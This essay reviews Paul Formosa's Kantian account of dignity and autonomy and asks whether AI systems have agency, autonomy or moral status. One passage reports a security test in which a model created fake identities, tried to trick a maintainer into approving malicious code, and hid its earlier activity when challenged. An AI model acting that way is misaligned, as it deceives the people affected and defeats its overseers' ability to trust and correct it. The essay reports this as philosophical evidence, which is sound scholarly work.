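# Paul Formosa on Kantian Ethics, Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence

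## Formosa's Kantian ethics of dignity

Paul Formosa is a moral philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney. In an interview with the university, he said his early work on moral evil led him to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, then to dignity, respect and autonomy in general, and later to how video games and artificial intelligence affect moral agency. Macquarie's staff pages now list him as the leader of a project on generative AI in the creative industries. He set out the moral theory behind this work in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection* (2017).

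Kant thought that morality rests on one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways. The Formula of Universal Law is a consistency test that requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to act on. The Formula of Humanity concerns the treatment of persons. Kant took the two to be equivalent. Formosa argues that they can't be, because the consistency test gives strongly counter-intuitive answers in important cases, including murder, and the Formula of Humanity does not. He builds his theory on the Formula of Humanity alone. He calls it Kantian ethics rather than Kant's ethics because, where Kant's texts conflict or are incomplete, he takes the most defensible option and supplies what is missing.

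Kant's formula of humanity says that people must treat humanity, in themselves as much as in others, "always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means". In *Dignity and Respect* (2014), Formosa takes "humanity" to mean the rational capacities that all persons have, rather than the human species, and adds that Kant also had in mind rational inhabitants of other planets.

### Two kinds of dignity

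The Roman *dignitas* was a rank held by a privileged few. In the 1966 International Covenants on Human Rights, everyone's rights derive from the inherent dignity of the human person. According to Formosa, both uses share the idea of a respect-worthy status, which is a standing in some group that is important enough to call for awe, reverence or esteem.

In *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity* (2014), Formosa and his Macquarie colleague Catriona Mackenzie distinguish two kinds of dignity that everyday speech runs together. Status dignity is an equal standing that a person either has or lacks, as in the remark that everyone has dignity. Achievement dignity comes in degrees and depends on conduct, as in the remark that a colleague lost her dignity at the office party. A man who bears a heavy loss with fortitude has a good deal of achievement dignity, but he forfeits some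 of it if he later loses his temper in public and abuses someone without cause. His status dignity does not change, and other people still have the same duties towards him.

The distinction also clears up a puzzle in Kant, who ascribes dignity to every rational being and elsewhere to the person who fulfils all his duties. Since hardly anyone fulfils all their duties, Kant would be saying both that everyone has dignity and that almost no one does if he meant the same thing by the word each time. Formosa and Mackenzie take the first claim to be about dignity as a status and the second to be about dignity as an achievement.

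In the 2017 book, achievement dignity is virtue. It involves mastering the passions that can overwhelm rational agency, committing oneself to morality no matter what sacrifices it requires, and cultivating feelings such as love and respect that support this commitment. Achievement dignity earns only esteem, so a virtuous person has no stronger claim than an immoral one to protection under the Formula of Humanity.

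Formosa holds that we should defer to persons' authority over their own lives and also treasure and support their rational capacities. He thus combines two responses to status dignity that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron contrasts: protecting and promoting dignity if it is a value, and deferring to whoever holds it if it is a rank. Most of what Formosa says about respect follows from this combination.

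### Who has dignity, and why

Formosa ties dignity to the capacity for morality because of the authority just mentioned. When a person chooses an end, the choice is supposed to count for other people, who should not override it and have some reason to help. Only a being that can act on principles others could also accept can claim this authority. A creature moved purely by impulse could not claim it, even if it got its way.

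Formosa's ethics rests on a constructivist view of dignity. He holds that the Formula of Humanity is a principle of practical reason itself, so it binds anyone who reasons about what to do, and that persons have absolute worth because reason requires everybody to treat them as having it. Moral realists about dignity instead hold that persons simply have absolute worth, and that duties towards them follow from that fact. Constructivism spares Formosa from having to explain a peculiar property of worth that exists independently of reason, but his argument then depends heavily on whether reasoning about what to do really does commit anyone to the formula. He acknowledges that he writes mainly for readers who already have some sympathy for the Kantian project.

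The capacity for morality is also demanding. Formosa and Mackenzie include in it the ability to think in terms of principles, put oneself in another's position, imagine different outcomes and apply general rules to particular cases with judgement. They also include an emotional side: moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings and self-respect. If dignity required all of these to be functioning, small children would have none, and many adults would have it only some of the time.

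Formosa and Mackenzie resolve this problem by distinguishing two senses of "capacity". Mary, who speaks no Finnish, lacks the capacity to speak it compared with a native speaker, but she has it compared with a dog, because she could learn with time, effort and a decent teacher. They argue that status dignity requires only this second kind of capacity. A newborn has it in latent form, and adults keep it through error, vice and considerable decline. In the book, Formosa prefers this reading for its justificatory force and its inclusivity. Appealing to inclusivity may look like fitting the definition to the desired answer, but the alternative is worse because it would permit using a two-year-old as a mere means.

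This account of dignity also makes room for human weakness, which critics often accuse Kantian ethics of ignoring. Formosa argues in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* that because dignity rests on rational capacities, the conditions under which people acquire, sustain and exercise those capacities matter morally. Upbringing and company affect these capacities for better and worse. Kant thought, for example, that spreading malicious rumours could dull people's moral feeling.

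Severe cognitive disability is the hard case. Formosa and Mackenzie reply that disabled people, given proper support, have repeatedly proved capable of far more than anyone expected, so almost everyone should get the benefit of the doubt. They take this as an argument for spending more on care. However, the argument applies only where there is uncertainty about what a person could do. Anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain, and people in a permanent vegetative state lack status dignity on this view, and the remaining duties concerning them are indirect. Formosa and Mackenzie also concede that the rival theory of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which requires only some active striving, includes a few human beings whom theirs excludes. Species membership neither confers dignity nor rules it out, so if an ape turned out to have dignity, it would have the same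 absolute worth as any human.

### What respect requires

In *Dignity and Respect*, Formosa divides the Formula of Humanity into a prohibition on using anyone merely as a means and a requirement to positively treat oneself and others as ends.

The prohibition allows ordinary ways of using people. A customer, for example, uses a baker to get bread and does her no wrong. Kant's example of misuse is a man who gets money by a false promise. Kant says the victim could not possibly agree to this way of behaving or share the end of the action. Philosophers have struggled to turn these remarks into a usable test. If the test requires people to share the same goal, tennis finalists wrong each other, since each wants the other to lose. If it requires that the other person always be able to stop the action by refusing, it is wrong to fight off an attacker who has not agreed to it.

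Formosa proposes that both parties must be able to share the action itself, on terms they both understand. Two chess players have opposed goals, but both will that a game of chess take place under the usual rules. The false promiser and his victim do not intend the same action, because the victim believes they are making and keeping a promise while the promiser is carrying out a swindle. The attacker has imposed violent terms on someone who never accepted them, and he has no valid complaint when his victim acts on the same terms.

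In most cases this means getting people's actual consent. Formosa allows exceptions of three sorts:

- The person cannot consent. A passer-by may perform CPR on an unconscious stranger whose heart has stopped, because she has a duty to preserve her own rational capacities and so would have to will it.
- Refusal does not count. A police officer may arrest a criminal who objects, since the criminal can regard himself as a joint author of the law that authorises the arrest.
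- Consent does not count. Nobody may keep a slave, even a willing one, because no one can rationally will an arrangement that degrades their own dignity.

Lies, force and intimidation are the standard ways of failing the test, because they push people towards somebody else's ends instead of letting them deliberate and choose. The prohibition also covers contempt, ridicule and arrogance, which may leave a person's ability to reason intact but treat her as worth less than others.

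Not all Kantians accept a test built on consent. In *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, Kleingeld draws a different account of the conditions from Kant's texts. *Never Merely as a Means* goes further, arguing that consent-based accounts fail even in fairly simple cases because they rely too heavily on the example of the false promise. Consent can alter the duty involved in promising, but the prohibition on using people merely as means also covers duties that hold whatever anyone agrees to. Formosa's discussion of the willing slave suggests that he partly agrees. He holds that slavery is wrong because of a prior duty to respect oneself, and the language of possible consent seems to add little to this. The dispute makes less difference for deception and coercion, where the consent test works best.

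The positive half of the formula asks people to make the permissible ends of others their own. Formosa, in *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* (2013), imagines someone who plans to paint a landscape at the weekend. Her friends now have a reason to help, perhaps by buying her a canvas, but no reason to paint landscapes themselves, since that would not help her. The duty leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much. It does not permit them to do whatever they think will make someone else happy, and Formosa rules out coercing people to make them happy even when the coercer is right about what would do so. People must also develop their own mental and physical powers and their moral character. They may help others do the same, by discussing philosophy or exercising with them, as long as they follow the other person's idea of self-improvement.

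### The charge that dignity is useless

Some critics would like to drop the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a "useless concept", and that respect for persons and their autonomy could replace it without loss. In a 2008 essay on the "stupidity" of dignity, the psychologist Steven Pinker called it a "squishy, subjective notion" that could not meet the moral demands people place on it. Formosa chooses not to go through the existing rebuttals. He says the best answer is to produce a coherent and useful conception of dignity, which he attempts in the rest of the book.

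This works fairly well against Pinker. A reader may reject Formosa's account of who has dignity or of what counts as a mere means, but he does give an account, and it yields verdicts about promises, arrests and slavery. Macklin is harder to answer, because Formosa himself treats "act in accordance with people's dignity" and "always treat persons with respect" as restatements of a single principle, which is close to what she said. Dignity does differ from autonomy, if autonomy means a person's actual choices. Respect for choices does not explain why a willing slave's consent is void, or what anyone owes to an infant who has made no choices yet. "Respect for persons" could cover both cases, but it would need an explanation of why persons call for respect, which Formosa uses dignity to provide.

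### Personal autonomy

Formosa distinguishes two senses of autonomy, or self-rule, in Kant. Autonomy of the will belongs to every rational being and grounds status dignity. Willing autonomously is an achievement, and people often fail at it. The 2013 article argues that Kant's account of willing autonomously bears on personal autonomy in today's sense, which is roughly governing one's own life by one's own values. Many philosophers hold that Kant has nothing to say about personal autonomy in this sense.

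Contemporary theories of autonomy differ on whether it matters what a person chooses. On procedural theories, only how she arrived at the choice matters. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people act autonomously when they want to have the desires they act on. The standard objection uses the example of a 1950s housewife who believes that a woman should be subservient to her husband. She has absorbed this norm from a sexist society, endorses it on reflection and lives by it. She passes Frankfurt's test, yet it seems odd to say that she governs herself.

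Substantive theories avoid the problem by restricting the values that an autonomous person can act on. A strong version specifies all the right ends and leaves little room for people to work out their own idea of a good life. Formosa reads Kant as offering a weak version, with one restriction that works rather like "safety first". People may pursue whatever they like, including for enjoyment, provided they would give it up if it became incompatible with the dignity of any person. The housewife is not autonomous in what she wills because she does not believe that a woman's will could have authority for a man. She still keeps her status dignity, and other people still have reason to help her with her permissible ends.

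Other weak theories require only self-respect and similar attitudes for autonomy. Formosa objects with the example of two women, Betty and Angela, who have both learned to measure their worth by their looks. Betty meets the standard and thinks well of herself, while Angela does neither. It would be strange if this made Betty autonomous and Angela not. On the Kantian view, neither is autonomous, because self-respect has to rest on the dignity that all persons share.

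The same restriction implies that nobody can do wrong autonomously, which many people will find hard to accept. Tony, a mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, extorts money from a shopkeeper. Formosa says that Tony is ruled by his desire for money and reputation, and points out that if the police stopped him he would be annoyed but would not demand that they respect his will. That may be right, but someone who does not already think that reason commands respect for dignity could just as well describe Tony as autonomous and wicked. Critics of substantive theories generally ask which values are the right ones and why, and the strength of the Kantian answer depends on the constructivist argument behind it.

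Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, relies on less contested claims. Procedural and substantive theorists typically agree that autonomy has authenticity and competency conditions. Authenticity conditions require that the values a person acts on be her own, and not the product of manipulation, coercion or oppression. Competency conditions require skills, such as reflecting critically on her values and imagining herself otherwise, and certain attitudes towards herself. She needs to respect her own agency, think her ends worthwhile, trust herself to carry them out and believe that she has worth. Oppression can damage both authenticity and competency, by instilling values that are not her own and by lowering her opinion of herself.

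Formosa adds that a person can have all the necessary skills and still lack autonomy if they have nothing worth choosing. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck alone in a dark pit can only decide whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear.

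## Whether AI systems have agency and autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" in a much weaker sense. In the 2021 article, Formosa defines machine autonomy as a computer's ability to respond to its surroundings by following a complex algorithm, without real-time human input. A machine has more autonomy if it can respond to more kinds of input and act by itself in a wider range of conditions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, still uses the word in much the same way. On one scale it presents, the highest level is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control.

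Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use two cars to distinguish machine autonomy from personal autonomy. A self-driving car that can navigate different routes has machine autonomy. A remote-controlled car has none, because someone must control it all the time. Neither car has personal autonomy, because neither has values of its own to live by. Both people and machines gain autonomy by taking on significant choices and lose it by handing them over. But only people have to worry about manipulation and surveillance, and only their autonomy calls for respect, so overriding a self-driving car's route does not wrong the car.

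Formosa and his co-authors place current AI near the machine end of this spectrum. They also make the stronger claim that current AI systems are not agents even in the most basic sense. They published the work in 2026 as a book chapter, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, with the same conclusions in its abstract.

### Basic agency

Formosa and colleagues define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They take three criteria for it from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Interactivity means perceiving and responding to one's surroundings. Autonomy, at this level, means acting without constant outside direction. Adaptability means being able to change one's behaviour through experience. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which moves towards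 nutrients and away from harmful substances, and keeps adjusting itself to survive, without conscious awareness.

Their case against current AI runs roughly as follows:

1. A basic agent pursues goals of its own and adapts to its environment as it goes along.
2. An AI system pursues objectives that people specified in advance.
3. It cannot learn from events as they happen, and it only reacts to prompts.
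4. It has no body with which to engage with an environment.
5. So an AI system only appears to pursue goals, and is not a basic agent.

The three criteria alone do not lead to this conclusion, because on a plain reading a robot that learned to walk by trial and error would meet all of them. Floridi attributes agency to ChatGPT, describing it as "agency without intelligence". Formosa and colleagues quote this phrase while arguing that ChatGPT has no agency.

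The stricter standard comes from enactivism, the view that cognition arises from a living body's interactions with its environment. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, places Floridi's approach at the permissive end of the range of views on AI agency and enactivism at the other end. People who agree on how a system works can therefore disagree on whether it is an agent because they apply different standards.

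Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the enactivist standard in detail. An agent must produce and maintain itself, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interaction with the environment. A bacterium does all three, and its norms come from what it needs to stay alive. A large language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Barandiaran and Almendros call it a "library-that-talks". *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) endorses their verdict because people keep these systems running and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, comes from outside them. Greater capability doesn't change this, since a model can get much better at mathematics without doing any more to maintain itself.

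None of this is Kantian. Kant ties morality to reason and will. In a passage quoted in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021), he says that the moral law extends even to God, "the infinite being as the supreme intelligence", who has no metabolism to maintain. A Kantian could agree that a bacterium is an agent and a language model is not, and still ask whether the model can reason about what to do. Formosa and colleagues think that the more sophisticated forms of autonomy emerge out of basic agency. This is plausible as a claim about how autonomy arose in animals, but it doesn't show that autonomy couldn't arise another way.

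### AI agents in 2026

The premise that AI systems are static and purely reactive is partly empirical, and it has become less plausible. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test received a research problem and described an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. The model then decided what to try next, and could cancel an experiment partway through. The run continued until it had used 40 hours of computing on a single chip or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts attempt the tasks under the same conditions. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task.

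Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without revealing the scoring method. The two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, but in almost every run they built test sets to measure their progress. Opus 5.0 often assembled these from public data that matched its guess about how the hidden scoring worked. This is hard to describe as merely reacting to a prompt, because a single instruction started a process that lasted for days, in which each step depended on what the earlier steps had found.

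Part of the premise is still true. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, do not change during a run, so whatever it works out is lost afterwards unless something outside the weights stores it. The models were also worse than the experts at checking their own results. The experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models' lack of originality does not distinguish them from the experts, however. Jaffe and Sherburn found no structural component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

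*TasteVal* also doesn't show whether a system has goals of its own, since the researchers chose the problem every time. It doesn't address AI systems' lack of a living body.

### Setting one's own goals

Formosa and colleagues draw on the authenticity and competency conditions described earlier to set three requirements for full autonomy. One is that agents must generate, modify and prioritise their own goals. Neither having preferences nor following objectives that somebody else programmed is enough.

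Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, came closer to testing this than Jaffe and Sherburn did. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, letting each model choose both the question and the research design. Graders compared each proposal with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. Almost all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. The models' questions did worse, although the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were good.

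The quality of the questions hardly matters for autonomy. A model is carrying out a request when it finds an excellent question because someone asked for one, while people who devote their lives to a dull question are still setting their own goals.

A security test gives better evidence that AI systems set goals. Fourie recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on its test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. While pursuing the test's goal, the model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had programmed these steps. Fourie treats such cases as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help with the goal it already has.

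This makes it hard to maintain that AI systems work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", as Formosa and colleagues put it. They can still say that the model chose only the means. An employer also sets an employee's tasks, but the employee took the job for her own reasons and can leave when they no longer apply. Nothing in the Mythos 5 case suggests that the model had any further purpose that the test served.

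### Genuine choice

An autonomous agent also needs a decent range of valuable options, which the man trapped in a pit in Raz's example lacks. The agent must choose among these options based on values it has critically endorsed. Formosa and colleagues say that current AI instead weighs options against pre-programmed criteria.

A model in *TasteVal* could propose almost any experiment that it could describe and that the rules allowed, and it had access to the internet. It had a much wider range of options than there is in the pit, so the range of options is not the problem.

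Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a different reason for denying that language models choose. These models assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and a random draw usually selects one. Keshet argues that this variability does not amount to choice or authorship, and that the outputs are neither commitments the system owns nor responses to reasons. Keshet is right about randomness, since a person who decided everything by rolling dice would not be more autonomous for it. But the best candidates for choice in an AI system do not depend on randomness. In one *TasteVal* variant, Opus 5.0 commonly predicted the numerical results of its experiments in advance and listed the conditions under which it would abandon them, which it could also do with the randomness switched off.

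Keshet also holds that input-output mappings learned from data fully characterise how a language model operates. That may be true, but a complete physical description of a brain wouldn't include reasons either, and people still act on reasons. Whether a system meets the requirement of genuine choice therefore depends on whether the values behind the choice are its own.

### Revising one's values

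Finally, autonomous agents must be able to examine and change the values that guide their choices. This requires some self-consciousness, since they must be aware of themselves as distinct agents who hold those values. Formosa and colleagues say that AI systems can process feedback and adjust their behaviour but cannot authentically revise their fundamental values.

They compare current AI to a person who has undergone severe oppressive socialisation, such as a 1950s housewife who endorses her own subservience. People impose values on an AI system through training, data and feedback, which often carry human biases, and the system cannot criticise what it has absorbed.

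Humans also get their values from outside. Children do not choose their parents, their first language or their earliest ideas of fairness. If an external origin were enough to make values inauthentic, nobody would be autonomous. The contrast between humans and AI systems holds only if people can revise the values they absorbed and AI systems cannot. Formosa and colleagues claim this but offer little argument for it.

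Formosa and colleagues cannot easily appeal to the content of the values. Formosa's Kantian objection to the housewife's norm is that it conflicts with her dignity, but a developer might train a model never to act against anyone's dignity. The model's values would be just as external as the housewife's, but a Kantian could find nothing wrong with them. The housewife is also a victim of her upbringing, because she had the capacity for something better. Formosa and colleagues do not mean that AI systems are victims in this sense, so the comparison fails here too.

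Much therefore depends on whether AI systems can revise their values. A chatbot can raise objections to a principle and give it up during a conversation, but its weights stay the same, and without some form of memory the next conversation starts from the old principle. A person who changes her mind about loyalty or meat usually starts from the new view the next day. This difference is the best reason to call current AI static, but it may not be permanent. The models in *TasteVal* could keep notes during a run, and an agent that kept notes for longer could record a change of principle and act on it later.

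It would still be unclear whether the change came from critical reflection or was another product of training. Two of the models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks. They evidently do not pursue every goal they are given, but the refusal presumably came from their training too. The 2026 experiments measure how well a model pursues a goal, and they provide almost no evidence about the premise that concerns revising values. That premise seems to me the strongest part of the case, though Formosa and colleagues do not say what would count as evidence against it.

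Autonomy also requires attitudes such as self-respect. A language model may produce the sentence "I respect myself", but Formosa and colleagues argue that it cannot develop self-respect, because it lacks the capacity for authentic self-understanding and self-valuing. The sentence is poor evidence of self-respect, because human writing is full of such remarks and a model trained on it would learn to produce them whether or not it had any attitude to itself. For the same reason, the sentence is no evidence that self-respect is absent, so that conclusion has to depend on the rest of their argument.

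### Could there be a Kantian machine?

Formosa and colleagues mostly describe what current systems lack, whereas Manna and Nath argue that a genuinely Kantian machine is not feasible at all. They are responding to the philosopher Thomas Powers, who suggested in 2006 that machines might be well suited to Kantian ethics because computers are good at following rules. A machine would also have no weakness of will, because it would act automatically once it had worked out what it ought to do.

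Manna and Nath argue that a machine's automatic obedience disqualifies it from moral agency. Kant thought that "ought" applies only to beings that can act against reason. A perfectly holy will would necessarily do the right thing, so commands would not apply to it. Manna and Nath add that a machine acts merely in conformity with duty, like Kant's merchant who charges everyone, including children, the same price because it is good for business. The machine follows rules that its programmer chose to make the user happy.

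They also argue that encoding the categorical imperative would turn it into a hypothetical one, a rule for reaching some further goal. That doesn't seem to follow, because a program can contain an unconditional rule. If the program lacks anything, it is the right motive for following the rule, which is the same objection as the argument from duty.

Manna and Nath's remaining argument is about freedom. Kant held that rational beings can begin a series of events independently of natural causes, while Manna and Nath regard AI systems as deterministic and unable to exceed their initial programming. But they also say that, for Kant, this freedom coexists with ordinary causation. Human brains belong to the natural world as much as computers do, so Manna and Nath need to explain why freedom and causation can coexist in humans but not in computers. They appeal to consciousness, which they take machines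 to lack. Readers who don't accept Kant's metaphysics of freedom can set this argument aside, since the case made by Formosa and colleagues does not depend on it.

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, agrees that AI systems are not moral agents but denies that this matters for alignment, the project of getting AI to act according to human values. A child who tells the truth because her parents forbid lying does the right thing, though she is not yet a full moral agent. Developers could likewise hold an AI system to Kantian principles without holding it morally responsible.

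Sanwoolu proposes training AI systems to apply Kant's Formula of Universal Law. A system would identify the maxim, or principle, behind an action, then apply Kant's consistency test to it. As a trial, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini about a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini rejected the maxim of using whatever appliances are available, regardless of their efficiency. It responded more favourably to using the oven this once while working towards something better. Sanwoolu admits that Gemini reasoned from bad consequences, such as wasted resources, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will. The systems would therefore need training, perhaps on examples of how a Kantian agent behaves.

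The oven example also illustrates a familiar difficulty with the formula, which is that the verdict changes with the description of the maxim even though the baking is the same. Sanwoolu replies that Kantians use practical judgement to decide which facts belong in a maxim, and that language models have a functional equivalent in the mechanism that lets them weigh each word against its context. This mechanism helps a model distinguish the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in "he lies down". But recognising that a promise made under duress is not binding is a different sort of task, and distinguishing word meanings is weak evidence that a model can do it.

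Formosa would object to Sanwoolu's choice of the Formula of Universal Law. Sanwoolu picks it because the other versions of the categorical imperative seem to require rationality and a will, and says that all the versions give the same results anyway. Formosa rejects both the claim that they are equivalent and the universal law test itself. But Sanwoolu's main idea could still hold under the Formula of Humanity. That formula protects the people affected by an action, and a developer can build a system that does not deceive them whether or not the system is a person.

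## Artificial moral agents and what we would owe them

Sanwoolu assumes that developers should build moral principles into AI systems, but philosophers of technology disagree about this. In *Making Moral Machines* (2020), Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, who works in Macquarie's computing department, argue that some machines should be artificial moral agents (AMAs), which make moral judgements and act on them without real-time human input. The paper does not rest on Kant or on any other single moral theory. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and classified only Formosa and Ryan's as clearly in favour of AMAs, two as opposed and seven as neutral.

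### Four levels of ethical machine

Formosa and Ryan use a classification by the philosopher James Moor:

- **Level 1, ethical impact agents**, are machines whose effects matter morally, such as a kettle that can burn someone's hand.
- **Level 2, implicit ethical agents**, behave well because of how engineers designed them, but they contain no representation of ethics. A cash machine pays out the right sum without any notion of honesty.
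- **Level 3, explicit ethical agents**, represent moral rules, norms or virtues, judge what would be good to do and act on the judgement. Moor compares them to chess programs, which represent the board and calculate a good move.
- **Level 4, full ethical agents**, do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Formosa and Ryan think the word "agent" makes little sense for a kettle, and reserve "AMA" for levels 3 and 4. Within level 3, a 3a machine handles moral problems in one domain, while a 3b machine can handle them almost anywhere, including in situations nobody designed it for. A 3b machine therefore does what a full ethical agent does, but without consciousness. Their example of level 3a is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller group, because it is programmed to treat maximising happiness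 as right. In 2020 they thought engineers could probably build a crude version, but they left open whether anyone should.

### Whether safety is enough

Formosa and Ryan were answering Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who argued in 2019 that engineers should aim for safe machines rather than moral ones. Almost any machine can hurt someone, they pointed out, but nobody thinks a toaster needs moral reasoning. A lift door that closes on people can be made safe with a sensor. In more delicate settings, a human can stay in charge. Corti, for example, is an AI system that listens to emergency calls and advises the operator on the risk of a heart attack, but the operator makes the decision.

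Formosa and Ryan agree about toasters and lifts. They reply that safety does not settle what a machine should do in three kinds of case:

- **Rescue.** A safe robot will not knock anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- **Conflict between people.** A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- **Conflict between safety and another value.** A robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take her medicine after she has decided not to.

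Even then, they think a machine needs moral judgement only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that engineers could build a separate rescue robot. They say the other conflicts arise only because people choose to leave machines in charge, and that the law could require a human to make the decision.

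The crash and the refused medicine are different problems. A car that is about to crash has no time to consult anyone, but regulators can decide years in advance whose safety comes first, so the car need not make that decision. A fixed rule works less well for the medicine, because the right response depends on what the patient understands, why she is refusing and how much harm would follow, but the robot usually has time to call a nurse.

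Formosa and Ryan therefore need cases that require immediate judgement. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves supply one, in which a woman who has had a few drinks is trying to escape a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car will not let the engine start. They use the example to show how hard it is to say in advance which uses of a technology are immoral. Formosa and Ryan point out that a car with a fixed rule will strand her. That is a good reply, although a drunk driver who only wants to get home could tell the car the same story. A car that judges such stories badly might do more harm than one with a fixed rule.

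The medicine case fits Formosa's ethics particularly well, since a robot that forces a pill on someone overrides her authority over her own life. But accepting the argument doesn't require Kantian ethics, since anyone who thinks competent patients may refuse treatment can accept it.

### The neo-Aristotelian critique

Sison and Redín's deeper objection is that machines do not act in the sense ethics requires. Aristotle distinguished making something, where the goal lies outside the maker, from acting well, which is its own goal. A level 3 machine chooses the means to a goal that its algorithm sets. Even if the algorithm is about ethics, they think the machine is only following it. They add that moral agency covers the whole of life, so an agent can't be morally good in only one domain the way a program can be good only at chess.

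The point about domains counts against level 3a, and Formosa's Kantian ethics supports it. The capacity for morality, as he and Mackenzie describe it, includes putting oneself in another's position and applying general rules with judgement, and a car that counts pedestrians can do neither. Formosa and colleagues have since moved towards this view, allowing that a system might count as a moral agent only if it can handle a sufficiently varied range of new cases. Conceding the point would change little for Formosa and Ryan, because a car may need to weigh moral considerations whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

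Sison and Redín also accuse Formosa and Ryan of begging the question by adopting a scale that calls every machine on it "ethical". This objection is less persuasive, since Formosa and Ryan decline to call machines at the lower two levels moral agents. The two sides are closer than they look on level 3b, because Sison and Redín say they would not hesitate to recognise the moral agency of such machines, though in 2021 they saw no such machines.

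### Do language models reach level 3b?

In 2020, Formosa and Ryan thought level 3b was some way off because they expected it to require common sense and an understanding of natural language. Today's leading language models have the scope that level 3b requires, since they can discuss moral problems in medicine, war or family life without a separate program for each. Formosa and Ryan don't require hand-written rules, and they count a neural network trained on ethical data as a potential explicit ethical agent. A model that works out in words what it ought to do, and then does it, literally fits their description.

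However, they do not act on their moral knowledge dependably enough. Mythos 5 used fake identities in the security test, even though a model of that kind can explain why fraud is wrong. One lapse would not disqualify a machine, since people also do things they know to be wrong, but a level 3b machine has to operate effectively on what it knows about ethics. Reiter and colleagues also think machine moral reasoning is limited, and suggest using it only as an aid. They rely partly on a 2020 survey of early prototypes, which is weak evidence about current models.

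Formosa and colleagues would add that apparent moral deliberation may be sophisticated pattern matching. This doesn't affect the classification, because level 3b depends on what a machine can do, but it exposes a tension in Formosa's work. The pedestrian-counting car is an artificial moral agent by the 2020 paper's standard but not even a basic agent by the 2025 paper's enactivist standard, although both papers start from Floridi and Sanders's three criteria.

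### Would building moral agents enslave them?

People mostly want robots as servants, but the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that Kantians cannot build moral agents for this purpose. As White explains the argument in *Autonomous Reboot*, a machine that met Kant's conditions for moral agency would be rational and free, so anyone who built it as a tool would be treating it merely as a means. Treating it as an end would involve giving it rights and a status like those of human beings, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to do.

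An artificial moral agent's freedom would be a further problem, because an agent that is free in Kant's sense can do wrong, and its makers want one that never will. Beavers, in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, concludes that we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour.

Formosa and Ryan think that what we would owe a machine depends on what kind of machine it is. Robotic vacuum cleaners need no moral capacities, so people can use them as they like. The pedestrian-counting car has no important moral status either. On one common view, rights require consciousness, intentionality and free will, so using a level 3b machine as a slave may not wrong it directly. A level 4 agent would have rights like ours, so enslaving it would be wrong. Formosa and Ryan say this is no reason not to build one, just as the wrongness of enslaving a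 baby is no reason not to have children.

Sison and Redín are astonished by this comparison and wonder whether Formosa and Ryan would permit child slavery. This misreads Formosa and Ryan, who are saying that slavery would be wrong in both cases. A better objection is that people have children and build robots for different reasons. A company that builds a level 4 agent for warehouse work plans to sell the agent's labour, whereas parents do not usually plan to sell their child's. If a couple had a child to get an unpaid farmhand, the plan itself would be objectionable.

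The Formula of Humanity allows mixed motives, because it forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. The couple may hope for help on the farm as long as they raise the child to choose her own life. The makers of a level 4 agent would likewise have to let it refuse the work, which would remove most of the commercial reason for building it. They might also owe it a good deal of care. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that we would probably owe human-grade AI more than we owe human strangers. This fits the comparison with parents, who owe more to their own children than to other people's.

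Formosa and Ryan then consider a maker who knows that other people will enslave the agent. They suggest it might still be better for the agent to exist in an unjust world than not to exist. They expect such agents to resist by refusing to work and demanding rights, and say people would have reasons to abolish the practice.

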